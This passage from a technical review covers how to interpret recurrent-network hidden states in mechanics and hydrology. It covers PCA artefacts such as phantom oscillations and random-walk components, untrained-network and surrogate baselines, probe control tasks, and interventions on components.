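The paper calls the first layer "almost purely elastic" because one component explains nearly all its variance. This shows that the states lie close to a straight line, but not which quantity varies along it. The interpretation is plausible, since the first layer receives only the strain, but the paper could have tested it by correlating the component with the strain. The extra components in the later layers could come from a single quantity stored along a curve, as in the earlier example.

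A more direct test of the hierarchy would apply a sudden strain, hold it constant, and measure how long each layer's state takes to settle.

### Averaging over paths that turn together

Guevara Garban and colleagues, who studied the metal plate with a hole, are more cautious. They generated 10,000 loading paths, each with four straight segments of 25 steps between randomly chosen strains, and kept 3,000 for testing. Their two-layer LSTM predicted the average stress in the plate with an error of 1.65 per cent. Two principal components explained about 88 per cent of the variance of its 64 hidden units. The averaged hidden states formed four clusters, one for each loading segment.

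The paper's abstract relates this low-dimensional structure to the history variables of the constitutive model. The evidence better supports the paper's analysis, according to which the units do not behave like classical history variables and the results do not characterise what the units encode.

All the paths turn at steps 25, 50 and 75, and averaging can produce a pattern from this shared timing alone. At each turn, a component of the strain is equally likely to take any value between $-a$ and $a$, where $a$ is 0.05. Its mean is zero and its mean square is $a^2/3$. After the first turn, at a fraction $u$ of the way from one turn to the next, the mean square over many paths is

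$$\left[(1-u)^2 + u^2\right]\frac{a^2}{3}$$

This falls to half its value midway through the segment and recovers by the next turn. A unit with no memory, responding only to the size of the current strain, would therefore trace a new arc in every segment once its values were averaged. All the plates also respond almost elastically for the same few steps after each turn.

Averaging also cancels signals that depend on the direction of the load. The network calculates three independent stress components from weighted sums of its hidden units, so the hidden state must vary along at least three directions in individual runs, but all three stresses average to nearly zero. The researchers also averaged the plot they used to inspect individual units, so this cancellation weakens their negative finding too.

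One further test avoided averaging by using a single path with eight segments, twice as long as the training paths. The prediction error was about 3 per cent, and the components formed eight arcs. But the strain path has eight straight segments, so a state that followed only the current strain would also split into eight pieces.

The few points away from the arcs are more informative. They come from the first one to four steps after each turn, when the plate responds almost elastically and plastic strain barely changes while total strain does. These phases are short here because the metal first yields at a strain of about 0.003, and a typical step changes the strain by 0.0032. During the rest of the path, plastic strain closely follows total strain. The formula from the previous section gives a correlation of 0.97 between the two for a one-dimensional metal that cycles between strains of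 −0.05 and 0.05 and yields at 0.007, a value that allows for some hardening.

Looking for plastic strain in this network would require smaller strains, segments of varying length, and principal components computed from pooled rather than averaged states.

### Matching single memory cells to snow and soil water

Hydrologists began looking for known quantities in recurrent networks before Koeppe and colleagues did. A river's flow depends on water that fell weeks or months earlier and was stored as snow or in the ground. Hydrological models calculate these stores explicitly, so the stores play the same role as history variables in a constitutive model.

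Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained one small LSTM for each of two American river basins. In one basin, 56 per cent of the precipitation falls in freezing weather, and in the other none does. Each network had 10 units and predicted one day's flow from the previous year of daily weather. The researchers had no measurements of the stored water, so they used simulated values from an established hydrological model. They correlated every entry of the cell state with the simulated snow, upper soil water and groundwater, and reported the correlations above 0.5. Several entries passed this threshold, some for more than one store.

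A correlation threshold of 0.5 is low for quantities that follow the seasons. The correlation between two sine waves with a period of one year is the cosine of their phase difference. It exceeds 0.5 in size whenever the peaks of one wave fall within two months of the peaks or troughs of the other, which happens for two-thirds of all possible shifts. Snow and soil water do not follow sine waves, but their yearly cycles can produce high correlations in a similar way.

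The size of a correlation was also a poor indicator of a store's importance. The correlation with groundwater was stronger in the drier basin, although groundwater and other slow sources supply only 44 per cent of the flow there, compared with 66 per cent in the wetter basin. Kratzert and colleagues could not explain this.

They had better evidence for one "snow cell". They measured how each weather input affected the cell that correlated most strongly with snow. Precipitation raised its value and solar radiation lowered it, and the inputs mattered only at temperatures around or below freezing. A cell that merely followed the seasonal temperature would not respond to precipitation in this way. This evidence comes from only one cell in one sample.

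Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, used 200 years of simulated data, so they knew the exact amounts of soil water and snow behind every flow value. They trained an LSTM with 28 hidden units to predict the flow, then picked the units that had the highest correlations with soil water and with snow. They describe the agreement as not very high. For example, the unit matched to snow declined much more gradually than the snow did.

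They also trained separate networks to predict the two stores and passed the results to the flow network. This reduced the typical error on the last 80 years from 0.72 to 0.50 according to their table, or from 0.78 to 0.45 according to their text. The separate networks learned from the simulated stores, which the plain LSTM never received, so the improvement reflects both extra training data and a different design.

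### Single cells, components and probes

An LSTM's design gives some reason to examine single entries of its cell state. Each entry has its own forget gate, so a single entry can represent a slowly emptying store if its gate stays close to 1. A principal component may mix entries that decay at different rates.

But a network can also spread one store over several entries. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022), Lees, Reece and colleagues expect dropout to encourage this, because it switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, which makes it risky to rely on a single unit.

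Searching single cells for the best match also involves more comparisons as the network grows. With three stores, 10 cells give 30 correlations and 200 cells give 600. Principal component analysis finds a few leading directions without using the stores, so a chance match among them is less likely, but the analysis can miss a store that explains little variance.

Lees and colleagues used a linear probe, which can still find such a store. They trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British basins from weather and fixed properties of each basin, without any data on soil moisture or snow depth. They then fitted separate penalised regressions to predict snow depth and the moisture in each of four soil layers from the whole cell state. Each regression used the same weights for all its basins, so it was unlikely to overfit any one of them.

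| Quantity | Median correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture, 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soil moisture, 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Soil moisture, 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Soil moisture, 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Snow depth, 33 snowy basins | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The abstract reports $R^2 > 0.8$, but only one of the squared medians exceeds 0.8. The paper also says that a correlation of 0.84 explains 84 per cent of the variance in snow depth, when the correct figure is 71 per cent.

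Even the squared correlations overstate the probe's accuracy, because a correlation within one basin isn't affected by errors in the basin's predicted average. The probe tracked changes in soil moisture but predicted values around the national average, even in much drier basins. Giving each basin its own offset corrected this.

The snow result depended on the choice of basins. When Lees and colleagues fitted the probe to all 669, the penalty reduced every weight to zero, and the probe found no snow signal. When they fitted it to the 33 basins where more than 5 per cent of precipitation falls as snow, they obtained the correlation of 0.84 from the same LSTM. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is missing from the network if that quantity hardly varies in most of the sample.

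In two control experiments, the researchers paired the cell states with soil moisture from the wrong basin or the wrong time, and the agreement declined. This suggests that the probe recovers information about a specific place and period. But the soil moisture came from ERA5-Land, a dataset that calculates it from weather without using soil measurements, so the probe shows that two weather-driven calculations agree. A partly independent check against satellite data gave similar results with lower correlations.

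### Networks that keep a water budget

Instead of searching a finished network for stored water, one can build a network whose state has to behave like stored water. *MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced an LSTM that conserves mass. Its cell state $c_t$ contains amounts of water, and a simplified form of the update is

$$m_t = R\,c_{t-1} + x_t\, i_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$

where $x_t$ is the precipitation. The entries of the input gate $i_t$ add up to 1, so they divide the precipitation among the cells. The matrix $R$ moves water between cells, and each of its columns also adds up to 1. The output gate $o_t$ releases part of the water. Adding up all the cells shows that the new storage plus the released water equals the old storage plus the precipitation. Some of the released water becomes river flow, and the rest leaves through a "trash cell" that stands for evaporation and other losses.

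In one basin, the sum of some of the cells resembled the snow calculated by a standard snow model, although the training data included no snow data. How the cells were chosen matters here, because even 10 cells can form 1,023 different sums. The network predicted river flow slightly less accurately overall than an ordinary LSTM, but it did better on high flows.

Conservation of mass does not determine what each store represents. *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron* (2024) compares several small networks with labelled stores. Adding a second path for water to leave the soil lowered the 40-year average of the "soil moisture" store from 549 to 269 millimetres. The store kept its label and units, but its value depended on the rest of the network.

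Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, tested whether such stores hold the right amount of water in the right place as well as at the right time. They divided a snowy basin in Colorado into cells 4 kilometres wide, gave each cell a fast and a slow store, and trained the network only on the flow at two gauges. One version could take in water only from precipitation, while a relaxed version could also add or remove water where that improved the prediction.

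Averaged over the basin, the stores correlated at up to 0.8 with soil moisture from a product that combines satellite measurements with a land model. In the strict version, the fast store more closely matched moisture at the surface and the slow store moisture around the roots, as their names suggest. However, the satellite record covers only about seven years of the test period, so it contains few independent seasonal cycles.

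The maps agreed much less well. The satellite product was wettest in the southwest of the basin, while the network stored most water along the western ridge and in the southeast. The satellite product may explain part of the disagreement, since it is coarser than the network's grid and relies heavily on its model when snow covers the ground. A conventional hydrological model produced a map somewhat closer to the network's. The training data could also explain the disagreement, because many different maps of stored water could produce the same flow at two gauges, so training constrains the timing of storage more than its location.

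The stores failed to represent snow. The network discarded much of the winter precipitation through the trash cell, whose outflow peaked around February, while the real snowpack kept growing until about April. The trash cell was meant to represent losses such as evaporation, but it correlated weakly or negatively with simulated evaporation, and its monthly correlation with precipitation was above 0.9.

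The lack of a clear snow store is probably due in part to how the network was trained. The strict version was trained on only 60 days of weather at a time and started each sequence with empty stores, so it could not carry snow over from December to May. But the relaxed version was trained on 180 days at a time and did not develop a clearer snow store, so the short sequences cannot be the only cause. Wang and colleagues suggest adding an explicit snow component.

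In May and June, the relaxed version created the water that was missing from its stores. This raised the $R^2$ of its predicted flow at the outlet from 0.76 to 0.81, but broke the water budget that had made its stores interpretable. The researchers advise against treating such stores as specific physical quantities without further validation.

### Networks with few or physical state variables

Researchers in mechanics have also tried to design networks whose state is easier to interpret. Bonatti and Mohr's minimal state cells limit a network to a small number of state variables, so an analyst can compare the whole state with the theory without choosing among components. Maia and colleagues report that these variables correlated well with those of the reference constitutive models. The variables may still be mixtures of the textbook ones, so the comparison requires regression.

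A small state does not guarantee correct behaviour. Maia and colleagues write that minimal state cells can give different answers when the same loading path is split into different steps, but Guevara Garban and colleagues say that the design prevents this. They may be describing different versions of the cell.

Maia and colleagues put complete constitutive models inside a physically recurrent neural network, which predicts the average stress in a composite of elastic fibres and a plastic matrix. An encoder converts the average strain into local strains at several fictitious points. At each point, an ordinary constitutive model calculates the stress and updates its own plastic strain. A decoder then combines the stresses. The plastic strains are the network's memory, and they follow the correct evolution equation by design.

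There is no need to search this memory for plastic strain, but the fictitious points do not automatically correspond to places in the real composite. Maia and colleagues found that the choice of decoder affects this correspondence. When the decoder's weights were suitably constrained, the stresses at the fictitious points could resemble those in a detailed simulation of the composite, even though the network had not been trained on them.

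## Matches that arise without learning, and the baselines that expose them

A component score can match a known function even if the network has learned nothing. Smooth recordings, small delays between units and the input itself can all produce components that look like waves, rates of change, decays or plastic strain. A baseline shows how closely these causes alone would match the function, but no single baseline detects all of them.

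### Waves from smooth recordings

The state of a recurrent network usually changes little from one step to the next. Shinn (2023) showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* that this smoothness can make PCA return oscillating components from data that contain no oscillation.

The cause lies in the matrix $\bar X \bar X^\top$. Its entry in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how similar the states at steps $s$ and $t$ are, and its eigenvectors are the component scores, up to scale. Suppose that this similarity depends only on the number of steps between the two times, so that the entry is $c(t-s)$. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the recording closes into a loop of $n$ steps. Multiplying the matrix by a wave then gives

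$$\sum_s c(t-s)\cos(\omega s + \varphi) = \hat c(\omega)\cos(\omega t + \varphi), \qquad \hat c(\omega) = \sum_k c(k)\cos(\omega k)$$

for every frequency $\omega$ that fits a whole number of cycles into the loop. Only the height of the wave changes, so the wave is an eigenvector whatever the function $c$ is. Its eigenvalue $\hat c(\omega)$ is the strength of that frequency in the recording. Smooth series consist mostly of low frequencies, so the first components are slow waves and the later ones are faster. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same link between components and waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a regular grid.

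In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built one signal from 50 random levels, each held for five steps, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The principal components of the copies are sines and cosines, although the signal jumps between random levels. If each copy were a unit of a network, the component scores would suggest that the network stores an oscillation.

*Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's article, points out that very different datasets can share the same slow frequencies and therefore the same components. So the shape of a component is a poor guide to its origin.

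A quick test for phantom waves is to shorten the recording. In a recording with open ends, the first three phantom waves typically complete about half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles. If the analyst recomputes the components from half of the recording, the periods of the phantom waves also halve, but an oscillation that comes from cyclic loading keeps its period.

### Derivatives from small delays

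Components can also resemble rates of change. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, the journal version of the study by Kobak and colleagues, explains how. Suppose that every unit carries the same signal $z$, with its own strength $a_i$ and its own small time shift $\tau_i$:

$$x_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

With $b_i = a_i\tau_i$, the whole state is

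$$x(t) \approx a\,z(t) + b\,z'(t)$$

If $z$ has mean zero and angle brackets denote averages over time, the covariance matrix of the units is

$$C \approx \langle z^2\rangle\,aa^\top + \langle z'^2\rangle\,bb^\top + \langle z z'\rangle\,(ab^\top + ba^\top)$$

The last term vanishes if the signal has the same size at the start and the end, because $zz'$ is the derivative of $z^2/2$. The appendix assumes that $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, which an analyst can arrange by measuring the shifts from their $a_i^2$-weighted average. The component directions are then $a$ and $b$, and the scores are proportional to the signal and its derivative. The next term in the approximation adds a component related to the second derivative.

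Even modest delays produce a visible second component. For a sine wave, the ratio of the second component's variance to the first's is about $(2\pi\sigma_\tau/P)^2$, where $P$ is the period and $\sigma_\tau$ is the standard deviation of the delays. If that standard deviation is 5 per cent of the period, the second component has about 9 per cent of the total variance.

In recordings from monkeys that compared two vibrations, the second and third decision-related components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The researchers think these two components are probably artefacts, because they pooled neurons from different sessions and response timing varied between sessions.

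Units in a recurrent network can lag by different amounts even without separate recording sessions. The unit described earlier that kept 99 per cent of its value at each step lagged 88 steps behind the strain. A layer of such units with different forget gates would yield one principal component that follows the strain and another that follows the strain rate. When the load on a viscoelastic material changes slowly compared with the material's time constant, the branch stress is nearly proportional to the strain rate, so delayed copies of the strain would look like a memory of the branch stress.

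Realigning the units can't show whether the network learned to store a rate of change, because a unit that holds a mixture of $z$ and $z'$ is the same, to first order, as one that holds a shifted copy of $z$. The analyst should instead compare the second score with the derivative of the first and check whether the same pair of components appears in an untrained network.

### Cosines from random walks

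In a random walk, each unit adds an independent random number to its value at every step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the principal components of such a walk to learn what to expect when researchers plot a network's weights during training. The same mathematics applies to recorded states.

The changes from step to step are pure noise, so if $B$ is the matrix that takes these differences, the expected similarity matrix $\bar X\bar X^\top$ is proportional to the pseudo-inverse of $B^\top B$. The eigenvectors of $B^\top B$ are cosines, so the scores are too. For a walk of $n$ steps in many dimensions, the $k$th score and its explained variance are approximately

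$$z_k(t) \propto \cos\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n}, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

When a network's state drifts at random, the first principal component explains 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. These shares do not depend on the number of units, provided it is large. The participation ratio is 2.5, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that a network with hundreds of units had learned a compact representation.

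The first score is half a cycle of a cosine, which falls steadily from one end of the recording to the other. Many known functions also move in one direction:

| Known function | Size of its correlation with the first score of a random walk |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.99 |
| Plastic strain of the bar that yields in five stages | 0.99 |
| Exponential decay over one decay time | 0.98 |
| Exponential decay over three decay times | 0.92 |

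A correlation of 0.99 with accumulated plastic strain in a single monotonic test is not evidence of learning. In *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn economists about a related problem with the components of many slowly changing series.

The first two principal components of a random walk can also look meaningful together. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second score against the first gives a smooth parabola. A network that stores one quantity along a curve can produce the same parabola.

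The random walk is a better model for some networks than for others. If a network receives only one number at each step and does little more than add these numbers up, all its units move together and the state drifts along a single line. Several independent inputs, added noise or chaotic activity make the state's path more like a random walk in many dimensions.

A new sequence exposes this artefact, because the next random walk is no more likely to drift along the directions in which the first happened to drift. A direction that explained 61 per cent of the variance in one walk of 208 units will on average explain 1/208, or about 0.5 per cent, in another. Analysts should therefore compute the directions on some sequences and report the explained variance on others.

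*Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* applies this idea to recordings from the visual cortex. The researchers computed components on part of each recording and measured the variance along them in the rest. They then shuffled the identities of the neurons in the held-out part 10,000 times to estimate the variance expected by chance. This leaves each neuron's time course intact, so the chance level reflects signals as smooth as the real ones.

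### Untrained networks and rival explanations

Held-out variance does not reveal whether a state merely follows its input. An untrained network's weights make it respond along the same directions in every sequence, so those directions will also explain variance in held-out sequences. As the plasticity case showed, plastic strain can stay close to the input strain, so a network that only follows the input strain may seem to store the plastic strain.

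The most direct baseline is an untrained network of the same size and design. The analyst repeats the whole analysis, with the same input sequences, on several such networks with different random starting weights. If they match the known functions as well as the trained network does, training did not produce the match.

An untrained network can hold more than one might expect. Kabayama and colleagues never trained the recurrent weights of their networks at all. The viscoelastic material offers a concrete example. Its branch stress is

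$$\sigma_1(t) = \tfrac13\left[\sigma(t) - m(t)\right], \qquad \dot m = \frac{\sigma - m}{0.25}$$

where $m$ is an average of the past stress that gives older values exponentially less weight. Apart from its recurrent weights and its tanh, a GRU unit with a fixed update gate computes such an average of its input. A linear probe could then recover the branch stress from two units, one that follows the current stress and one that averages it, without any training.

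However, the unit must forget at the right speed. With common default settings, the gates of an untrained GRU or LSTM are close to 0.5, so the old state halves at each step and only about 0.1 per cent of it remains after ten steps. The average above has a time constant of 2,500 steps in the published data, so an untrained network with default settings would not provide it, and the trained network would look impressive simply because its memory lasts longer.

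A fairer baseline gives the untrained network a memory of similar length. For a memory of $T$ steps, the analyst can set the offset of an LSTM's forget gate to $\ln(T-1)$, or that of a GRU's update gate to $-\ln(T-1)$. For 2,500 steps, these offsets are about 7.8 and −7.8. Both baselines are worth reporting, because the difference between them shows how much of the match depends on memory length alone. A third baseline is a network trained on a different task with the same inputs, since any training may change how the state moves.

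Even if a component matches a quantity much better in a trained network than in an untrained one, it may be following a different quantity, because training may simply have strengthened the network's representation of its output. The analyst should therefore score the input and the output as rival explanations, using the same measure and the same sequences. Adding the plastic strain to a regression that already contains strain and stress cannot improve the fit, because in the simple metal the plastic strain is a weighted difference of the two. It is more useful to compare the candidates one at a time, on sequences in which they differ.

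A slow leading component is not a sign of learning either. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* simulates networks with random connections and presents a theory that predicts that components with more variance change more slowly. The researchers found this pattern in all their brain recordings.

### Surrogate data and unrelated functions

Surrogate data differ from a trained network's recorded states in fewer ways than an untrained network's states do. They are artificial recordings that keep simple properties of the real one, such as its smoothness and the covariance of its units, and are otherwise random. If they match the known function as well as the real recording does, those properties are enough to explain the match.

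Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed this approach for data arranged by time, neuron and experimental condition. Their surrogate datasets preserve the averages and covariances along each of these three dimensions. They used these datasets to check whether published findings about the prefrontal and motor cortex were by-products of these covariances.

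A simpler version for a single sequence is

$$\tilde X = A\,G\,B^\top, \qquad AA^\top = \Sigma_T, \qquad BB^\top = \Sigma_U$$

where $G$ is a matrix of independent normal random numbers, $\Sigma_T$ the covariance between time steps, scaled so that its diagonal averages 1, and $\Sigma_U$ the covariance between units. Suppose that $m$ out of $M$ surrogates match the known function at least as well as the real recording. The probability of such a match by chance is then about $(m+1)/(M+1)$. With 1,000 surrogates, the smallest value this can give is about 0.001.

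$\Sigma_T$ must be estimated from many sequences. The eigenvectors of a single sequence's time covariance are its own component scores, so surrogates built from that sequence alone would reproduce the curves under test. With many sequences, $\Sigma_T$ keeps only the structure they share. In the metal plate study, the shared structure would include the timing of the turns, so the surrogates would test whether that timing is enough to produce the observed pattern.

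Surrogates must also go through the same processing as the real data. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, analysed 95 neurons of a sea slug and found that fewer components were needed to explain 80 or 90 per cent of the variance as the time steps became longer. Smoothing or averaging only the real recording would therefore create a difference from the surrogates that has nothing to do with what the network stores.

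A less demanding alternative keeps the state unchanged and replaces the known function. The analyst compares a component score with the plastic strain of its own sequence and with those of, say, 999 other sequences from the same generator. All these functions are equally smooth and have the same typical shape. If the correct function ranks no higher than the middle of the 1,000, the match reflects only their common form. Lees and colleagues did something similar when they paired their network with soil moisture from the wrong basin.

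This comparison detects phantom waves and drift, but a state that copies its input will still pass, because the plastic strain of the correct sequence resembles that sequence's input, whereas those of other sequences do not. The analysis therefore still has to include the input as a rival explanation.

Shuffling the time steps is a much weaker check, because it destroys the smoothness of both real signals and phantom waves.

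### Random planes and a stronger competitor

When an analyst chooses a direction or a plane, a natural question is whether a random one would have done as well. A study of October 2026 illustrates how little it can take to win this comparison. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, developed a method that searches for a plane in which the state rotates steadily. For centred coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a plane, the rotation at each moment is

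$$j = x_1\dot x_2 - x_2\dot x_1$$

The method adds up $j$ over short segments of the recording and looks for the plane where the squared mean of these sums is largest relative to their variance.

The researchers trained a recurrent network of 64 units to respond to a cue that arrived at a random time. They chose the plane from the network's activity without any cue. They then measured how steeply the strength of the response changed across the plane, depending on where the state was just before the cue. For comparison, they did the same in mice that had learned to pull a lever when they heard a tone, using the probability of a pull as the response:

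| Plane | Gradient in the network | Gradient in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for rotation | 0.268 | 0.151 |
| First two principal components | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| jPCA, which looks for rotation among the leading components | 0.255 | 0.078 |

In the network, the chosen plane beat all 1,000 random planes, but its gradient was only about 6 per cent higher than that of the ordinary principal components. Chen and colleagues report this small difference and suggest that the simple task made the network's activity low-dimensional, so different methods found nearly the same plane. Humphries likewise notes that simple tasks may use only a few of the dimensions available to a population of neurons.

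Random planes are easy to beat because most contain little of any particular direction. Suppose the state varied equally in all 64 directions and the response depended on only one. The chance that a random plane contains more than a quarter of that direction, measured by squared length, is $0.75^{31}$, or about 1 in 7,500. So a plane that contained only a quarter of it would usually beat all of 1,000 random planes. A real network's activity is less evenly spread, but the comparison still shows only that the chosen plane is better than an arbitrary one.

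The mouse data are stronger evidence that the special search found something ordinary principal components missed. The chosen plane held only 0.6 per cent of the variance at rest, compared with 87 per cent for the first two principal components, yet its gradient was three times as steep. That gradient was also near the top of the distribution for 2,000 random planes.

To test the rotation, the researchers shuffled the time points in the mouse and human recordings and searched again for the best plane. The rotation became much weaker and lost its order. This shows that the rotation depends on the order of the states, but shuffling also removes the smoothness of the series. Surrogates that keep the smoothness but have no preferred direction of rotation would be a harder test. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA can find rotations where none exist.

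Chen and colleagues also point out that the activity of their trained network rotated, although they had not built rotation into it. This is less surprising given the network's random starting weights. A random matrix of this kind with 64 rows has on average only about seven real eigenvalues. The others come in pairs, and each pair makes the activity rotate in a plane near the resting state. The network therefore has about 29 such planes before training begins. Running the same search on the untrained network would show how much of the rotation came from training.

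### Control tasks for probes

A probe has many weights to adjust, so it may learn a quantity that the network never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline for networks that process language. They assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary and trained the probe to predict it. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If selectivity is low, even high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the network represents the quantity being probed.

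A control task for a material should be about as hard to compute from the inputs as the real one. One choice is the plastic strain of a different metal. If the network was trained on a metal with a yield stress of 0.6, the analyst can also probe it for the plastic strains of metals with yield stresses of 0.3 and 0.9. These series also have flat stretches and depend on the same inputs, but storing them would not help the network with its task. An $R^2$ as high for the wrong metals as for the right one would show that the probe can construct plastic strain from the network's general memory of its inputs.

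The functions for different metals can be strongly correlated, especially when the strains are large, so we should expect small differences in $R^2$. Sequences with small strains separate the functions better. The analyst should fit every probe with the same penalty and the same number of sequences, and run the control on the untrained network as well.

### Does structure in nuclear physics survive the checks?

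A striking component can still be meaningful despite these artefacts. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) argues that its components are not phantom oscillations. The paper's network predicts properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. It is not recurrent, but it learns a vector, called an embedding, for each number. If neighbouring numbers have similar vectors, the order of the numbers can produce phantom waves just as the order of time steps does.

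The three leading components of the embeddings form a helix and separate even numbers from odd ones. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons to take such components seriously. When they set all but the leading components to zero and passed the result through the rest of the network, the network kept most of its accuracy. They also argue that the patterns are richer than those expected from noise.

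The accuracy test supports the leading components as a group but not their individual shapes, because any rotation of the same few directions would give identical predictions. Phantom waves could also pass the test, since a few slow waves can reproduce a smooth dependence on the number of protons.

The argument from richness is stronger for some patterns than for others. A helix needs a steady trend and two waves of the same frequency, a quarter cycle apart. Smoothness can produce such pairs of waves, and many quantities in nuclear physics grow steadily with the size of the nucleus, so the shape alone is weak evidence. The separation of even and odd numbers is harder to explain by smoothness, because it is the fastest possible oscillation and would be the last component in smooth data. In a random walk over 118 proton numbers, the alternating component would have about 5,600 times less variance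 than the first component. In the network it is the third component, and it has a basis in nuclear theory, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

The experiments are better evidence than either of the two stated arguments. The researchers trained networks on different targets and saw the helix only when the network had to predict the binding energy, which is the energy needed to break a nucleus apart. The even-odd split was clearest for the energies needed to remove particles from a nucleus. If these patterns came only from the order of the numbers, we would not expect them to depend on the target. The researchers also trained networks on between 10 and 90 per cent of the data. All the networks fitted their training data well, but those with more orderly embeddings and a clearer even-odd split made smaller errors on new nuclei.

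When the researchers trained the network without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the embeddings formed a continuous line but no helix, and the accuracy on new nuclei was broadly similar. A network can therefore predict binding energies without the helix, which is one way to represent the data and is favoured by training with weight decay.

The researchers also compared components of a later layer with terms from nuclear theory, using a measure similar to correlation. They describe the matches as visually compelling but report no baseline for them. The first component matches a term that grows in proportion to the total number of particles, but many smooth, increasing functions would also match that term. Another component has a staircase pattern that resembles the effect of the "magic numbers", at which nuclei are especially stable. This match is more specific, and one could easily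 test it by recalculating the theoretical term with the magic numbers moved and checking whether the similarity falls.

### Artefacts and baselines

| Artefact | Symptom | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Waves from smoothness | Periods shrink when the recording is shortened | Surrogates or unrelated functions of equal smoothness |
| Random walk | First score is half a cosine and explains about 61% of the variance | Explained variance on new sequences |
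| Delays between units | Second score resembles the derivative of the first | That derivative as a rival; an untrained network |
| State that follows its input | Score keeps changing where the known function stands still | Input and output as rivals; an untrained network with equally long memory |
| Search for a special plane | Plane beats random ones but hardly beats principal components | Ordinary components; the same search in an untrained network |
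| Flexible probe | Probe also recovers quantities the network has no reason to store | Control task |

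## Testing whether the network uses the matched component

A component can match a known function and beat every baseline, yet contribute nothing to the network's predictions. The direct test of whether the network uses the component is to intervene on the component's score, after stating the expected effect.

### Variance is not use

Suppose a state holds two uncorrelated signals at right angles to each other. One has a standard deviation of 10, and the output layer gives it zero weight. The other has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the output layer multiplies it by 100. The first principal component matches the large signal and explains 100/100.01, or 99.99 per cent, of the variance in the state. But all the variation in the output, which has a standard deviation of 10, comes from the second component.

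For any output $y = w^\top h$, the contributions of the components add up as

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \sum_k (w^\top v_k)^2\,\lambda_k$$

where $v_k$ is a component direction and $\lambda_k$ the variance along it. An analyst who has the output weights $w$ can compute every term of this sum without running the network again.

The formula covers only the direct path from state to output. Suppose the output depends directly only on unit 2, and at each step unit 2 takes unit 1's previous value. Unit 1 adds nothing to the current output, but it determines the next one. A term of zero therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use a component, so we also have to track how an intervention changes later states.

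### How large the gap is in trained networks

Schuessler and colleagues found such a gap in networks that produced a rotating signal. When the output weights were large, two components held almost none of the output. They repeated the comparison on five neuroscience tasks, counting the components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance and those needed to fit the output with an $R^2$ of 0.9. Large output weights raised both counts, but the number needed to fit the output rose much more.

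The size of the output weights at the start of training largely decided the outcome. Training could change all the weights, and it did enlarge the small output weights somewhat, but a wide difference remained. Schuessler and colleagues note that standard software starts with large output weights. With default settings, an analyst should therefore not expect the leading components to resemble the output. (These networks learned with added noise. Without it, large output weights can lead to other, unstable solutions.)

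How much variance a quantity explains also depends on the kind of quantity it is. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small feedforward networks to output two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks output both perfectly on new data, and the last layer computed both as weighted sums of the activity of the units feeding into it. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*, a discussion of these experiments for neuroscientists, that the easy property explained over half the variance of those units and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

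Part of the difference in variance between the easy and hard properties came from the order of learning. When the researchers taught the network the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A nonlinear property can also take several forms that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rare properties took up less variance than common ones. A probe could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so the property that dominated the trained state was also the one that needed the least learning.

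Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also studied transformers and image networks, where the bias sometimes weakened or reversed, but they did not study recurrent networks. If a recurrent network trained on a metal shares the bias, its leading component would tend to follow the strain, which is the network's input. Plastic strain, which depends on the past through a sharp yield limit, would account for less of the variance even if the stress depended equally on both.

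### Removing a component

Three of the four common interventions use one formula. With $z = v^\top(h - \mu)$ as the current score and $\mu$ as the average state, the new state is

$$h' = h + (z^* - z)\,v$$

Setting $z^*$ to 0 removes the component, setting it to $z + \delta$ shifts the state, and setting it to the score from another sequence swaps the two scores. The remaining intervention keeps only the first few components and sets all other scores to 0.

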